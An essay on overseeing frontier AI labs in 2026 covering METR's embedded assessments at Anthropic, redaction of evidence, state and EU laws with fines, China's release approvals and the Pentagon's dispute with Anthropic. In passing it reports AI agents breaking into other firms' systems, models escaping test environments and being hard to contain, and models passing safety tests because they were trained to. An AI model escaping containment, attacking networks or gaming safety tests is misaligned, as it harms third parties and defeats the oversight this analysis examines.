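METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access matters. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

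Later in the year METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. It also thought that the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set itself.

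For a later, longer assessment, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the staff found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors.

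Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that assessment. The rules it announced in October limit removals to set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models, so later reports may contain more. But much of the evidence about a model's risks would be found in its design, and Anthropic could remove nearly as much as before if it interpreted that category broadly. METR may describe what Anthropic removes and comment on whether this was justified, so readers can at least tell how much they are relying on METR's judgement.

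In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR's assessments should be relied on. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and that METR itself acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline the job. However, METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, and its reviews have been openly critical, which does not suggest a captured organisation. Anthropic's power to withdraw access is the more serious weakness, because an assessor who expects to lose access may soften a finding without being asked.

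Assessors also lack an agreed standard to check against. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says more broadly that companies seldom state their safety claims precisely enough for anyone to prove them wrong. A model can also score well on a safety test because it was trained to pass it. Even if an auditor confirms that a company ran the tests it promised, nobody can yet confirm that a model that passes them is safe.

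### Did the government bring the assessors in?

The dates suggest the state played a small part. METR had been testing models since 2023. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Amodei and Altman made their promises about two weeks before the companies signed the White House accord.

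The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to do less. Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's, but the November programme gives them limited access to agreed subjects. Many safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He thinks the programme plausibly does fulfil the accord, and he welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. He hopes it will lead to fuller access.

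Governments may still have had an indirect influence. Companies that expect regulation have a reason to show that they can regulate themselves, as Genentech and Eli Lilly did when they registered their recombinant DNA work with NIH in the late 1970s. The Straits Times reported that 73 per cent of Americans in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Such concern makes a law more likely, but the break-ins by AI agents had damaged the companies' reputations at the same time, so it is impossible to separate their fear of regulation from their fear of losing customers.

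Governments also have their own testers. AISI and its American counterpart have found weaknesses that labs then fixed, and they can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit lacks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, that both institutes had worked with it on testing. Outside assessors received early versions of OpenAI's o3 model as well as the release candidates.

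However, the British institute, like METR, depends on labs' permission. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. British observers feared that the US government would become the only one able to review frontier models. That same month, Anthropic promised more access than ever to outsiders of its own choosing.

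### Laws with fines

By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws aimed at frontier labs. Each law identifies the most capable models partly by the number of calculations used to train them.

| Law | Models or companies covered | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to pose "systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
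| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU AI Act requires a company whose AI model poses systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a more detailed code of practice. Companies that sign the code agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks before release, and normally to have outside evaluators test the model. Signatories must also report the most urgent incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure,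 within two days of learning that their model was involved.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission is the only one of the three authorities with a clear power over release. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

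SB 53 relies on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally, and it may not punish employees who report a serious danger. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a company can meet the framework requirement by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

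In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the rest close to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, but the final version requires little that leading labs were not already doing. By contrast, when American carmakers won delays and weaker limits under the Clean Air Act in much the same way, most existing engines still could not meet the interim limits.

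### What the laws have changed so far

The best-documented effects are on reporting. Labs published frameworks to comply with SB 53, including some labs that had previously published only drafts or looser policies. Anthropic released its framework in December 2025 and said it had followed many of the practices for years, so the law mainly makes it harder for such a company to stop following them.

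The law has also changed what happens when someone accuses a lab of ignoring its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Under the Seoul promise the matter would have ended there, as it did with Gemini. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company for not following its framework. But a company with a vague or weak framework now has less legal risk than one with a precise and strict one.

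No one has published an estimate of how much any of these laws has changed testing or delayed releases. In principle, researchers could compare companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, much as they compared firms around the thresholds of the European carbon market. But that market covered thousands of firms, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Many of these companies are also subject to all the laws and have signed most of the promises, so even a clear change in 2026 would be hard to attribute to any one law or promise.

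The fines give some idea of how labs might respond to legal duties. Suppose a lab with annual revenue of $40 billion, about OpenAI's rate in the third quarter of 2026, could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model a month early.

| Law | Largest fine for one violation | Chance of being fined at which skipping the test stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | None: even a certain fine leaves $299 million |
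| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 25% |

Such a company takes in the amount of the California fine every 13 minutes, so the fine alone would not change its choice, though a court case could still matter if it frightened customers or investors. The European fine is large enough to change the choice if the company expects the Commission to detect the violation and impose a fine near the maximum. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, so labs have little experience to judge how likely that is.

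### China, where the state can stop a release

Chinese companies have much less choice. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their models with the authorities before offering the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and show that it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. Many of the risks listed in the standard concern political content.

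This changed both when companies released their models and how the models behaved, a clearer effect than most other policies aimed at AI developers have had. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but restricted access until it had official approval. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services. Chinese chatbots routinely refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, which companies would have no commercial reason to block so thoroughly.

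Models changed in the ways the state tested for. The rules do not cover models that a company only develops or uses internally, although a model that escapes human control could do damage before its release. Safety frameworks for catastrophic risks were voluntary in China too, and none of the three Chinese companies that promised them in Seoul published one. A government that can block a release can therefore change a model quickly, but whether this makes the model less dangerous depends on what officials want to prevent and know how to test.

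### When the state wants fewer limits

Governments do not always push companies towards caution. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems.

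Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A company needs some ability to influence its models to enforce any limit on how customers use them, so the ruling could make safety conditions a liability for companies that sell to the military.

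The Pentagon's position rests on a respectable argument that elected governments, not private suppliers, should decide how to defend a country. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head, took a similar position with its staff. Altman told employees who might object to particular military strikes, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt. But the designation went further than choosing another supplier, because it punished a company for trying to keep a precaution and so gave its competitors a reason not to ask for one.

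Anthropic refused to drop its conditions, helped by its large private income. Financial independence protects labs from a government that wants fewer limits as well as from a cautious funder. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, less than three months after California's governor signed SB 53.

### Why safety might delay the next models

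Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain in internal tests. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Employees' opinions and companies' statements about what they may do are weaker evidence than a cancelled release.

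If the delays happen, technical difficulty will probably be the main reason. Cotra notes that both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning training to improve safety after the incidents in which their models misbehaved. A lab worried only about breaking a law on releases would have no reason to slow training. A model that breaks out of its test environment is also a bad product, since few businesses want software that might attack someone else's network.

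Employees probably affect how the companies respond. Researchers who understand frontier models are scarce, and a lab that loses them falls behind, so managers have to take their objections seriously. Staff can also talk to journalists, as some evidently did in this case. But Axios found them divided. Some think the problems can be fixed, others want training to stop, and there is a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Staff pressure could therefore lead to a delay without making the models less dangerous.

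Liability is another plausible reason, since a company whose agents break into another firm's systems could be sued, and the damages could far exceed any fine under SB 53. But liability gives a lab nearly as much reason to worry about internal models as about public ones, because some of the agents that broke into outside systems were models that labs were still testing. It would therefore be a stronger reason to improve containment than simply to delay.

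Public policy is the least likely of the four to be the main cause, though it could strengthen the others. The White House accord and the Paris Call set no limit that a model could exceed. SB 53 requires labs to follow their own frameworks, so a company that finds a model above one of its thresholds now takes a legal risk if it releases the model without the promised safeguards. The law also protects employees who speak up. In Europe a lab could face a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

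These explanations predict different behaviour. If European law were the main obstacle, companies would release their new models in the United States first. If they were mainly worried about customer lawsuits, they would hold back the public versions but keep using the models heavily themselves. If they could not control the models, they would probably also restrict internal use and keep training slow until their tests improved. Outsiders can easily observe the first behaviour, but only employees, embedded assessors and, through SB 53's confidential summaries, Californian officials can see the other two.
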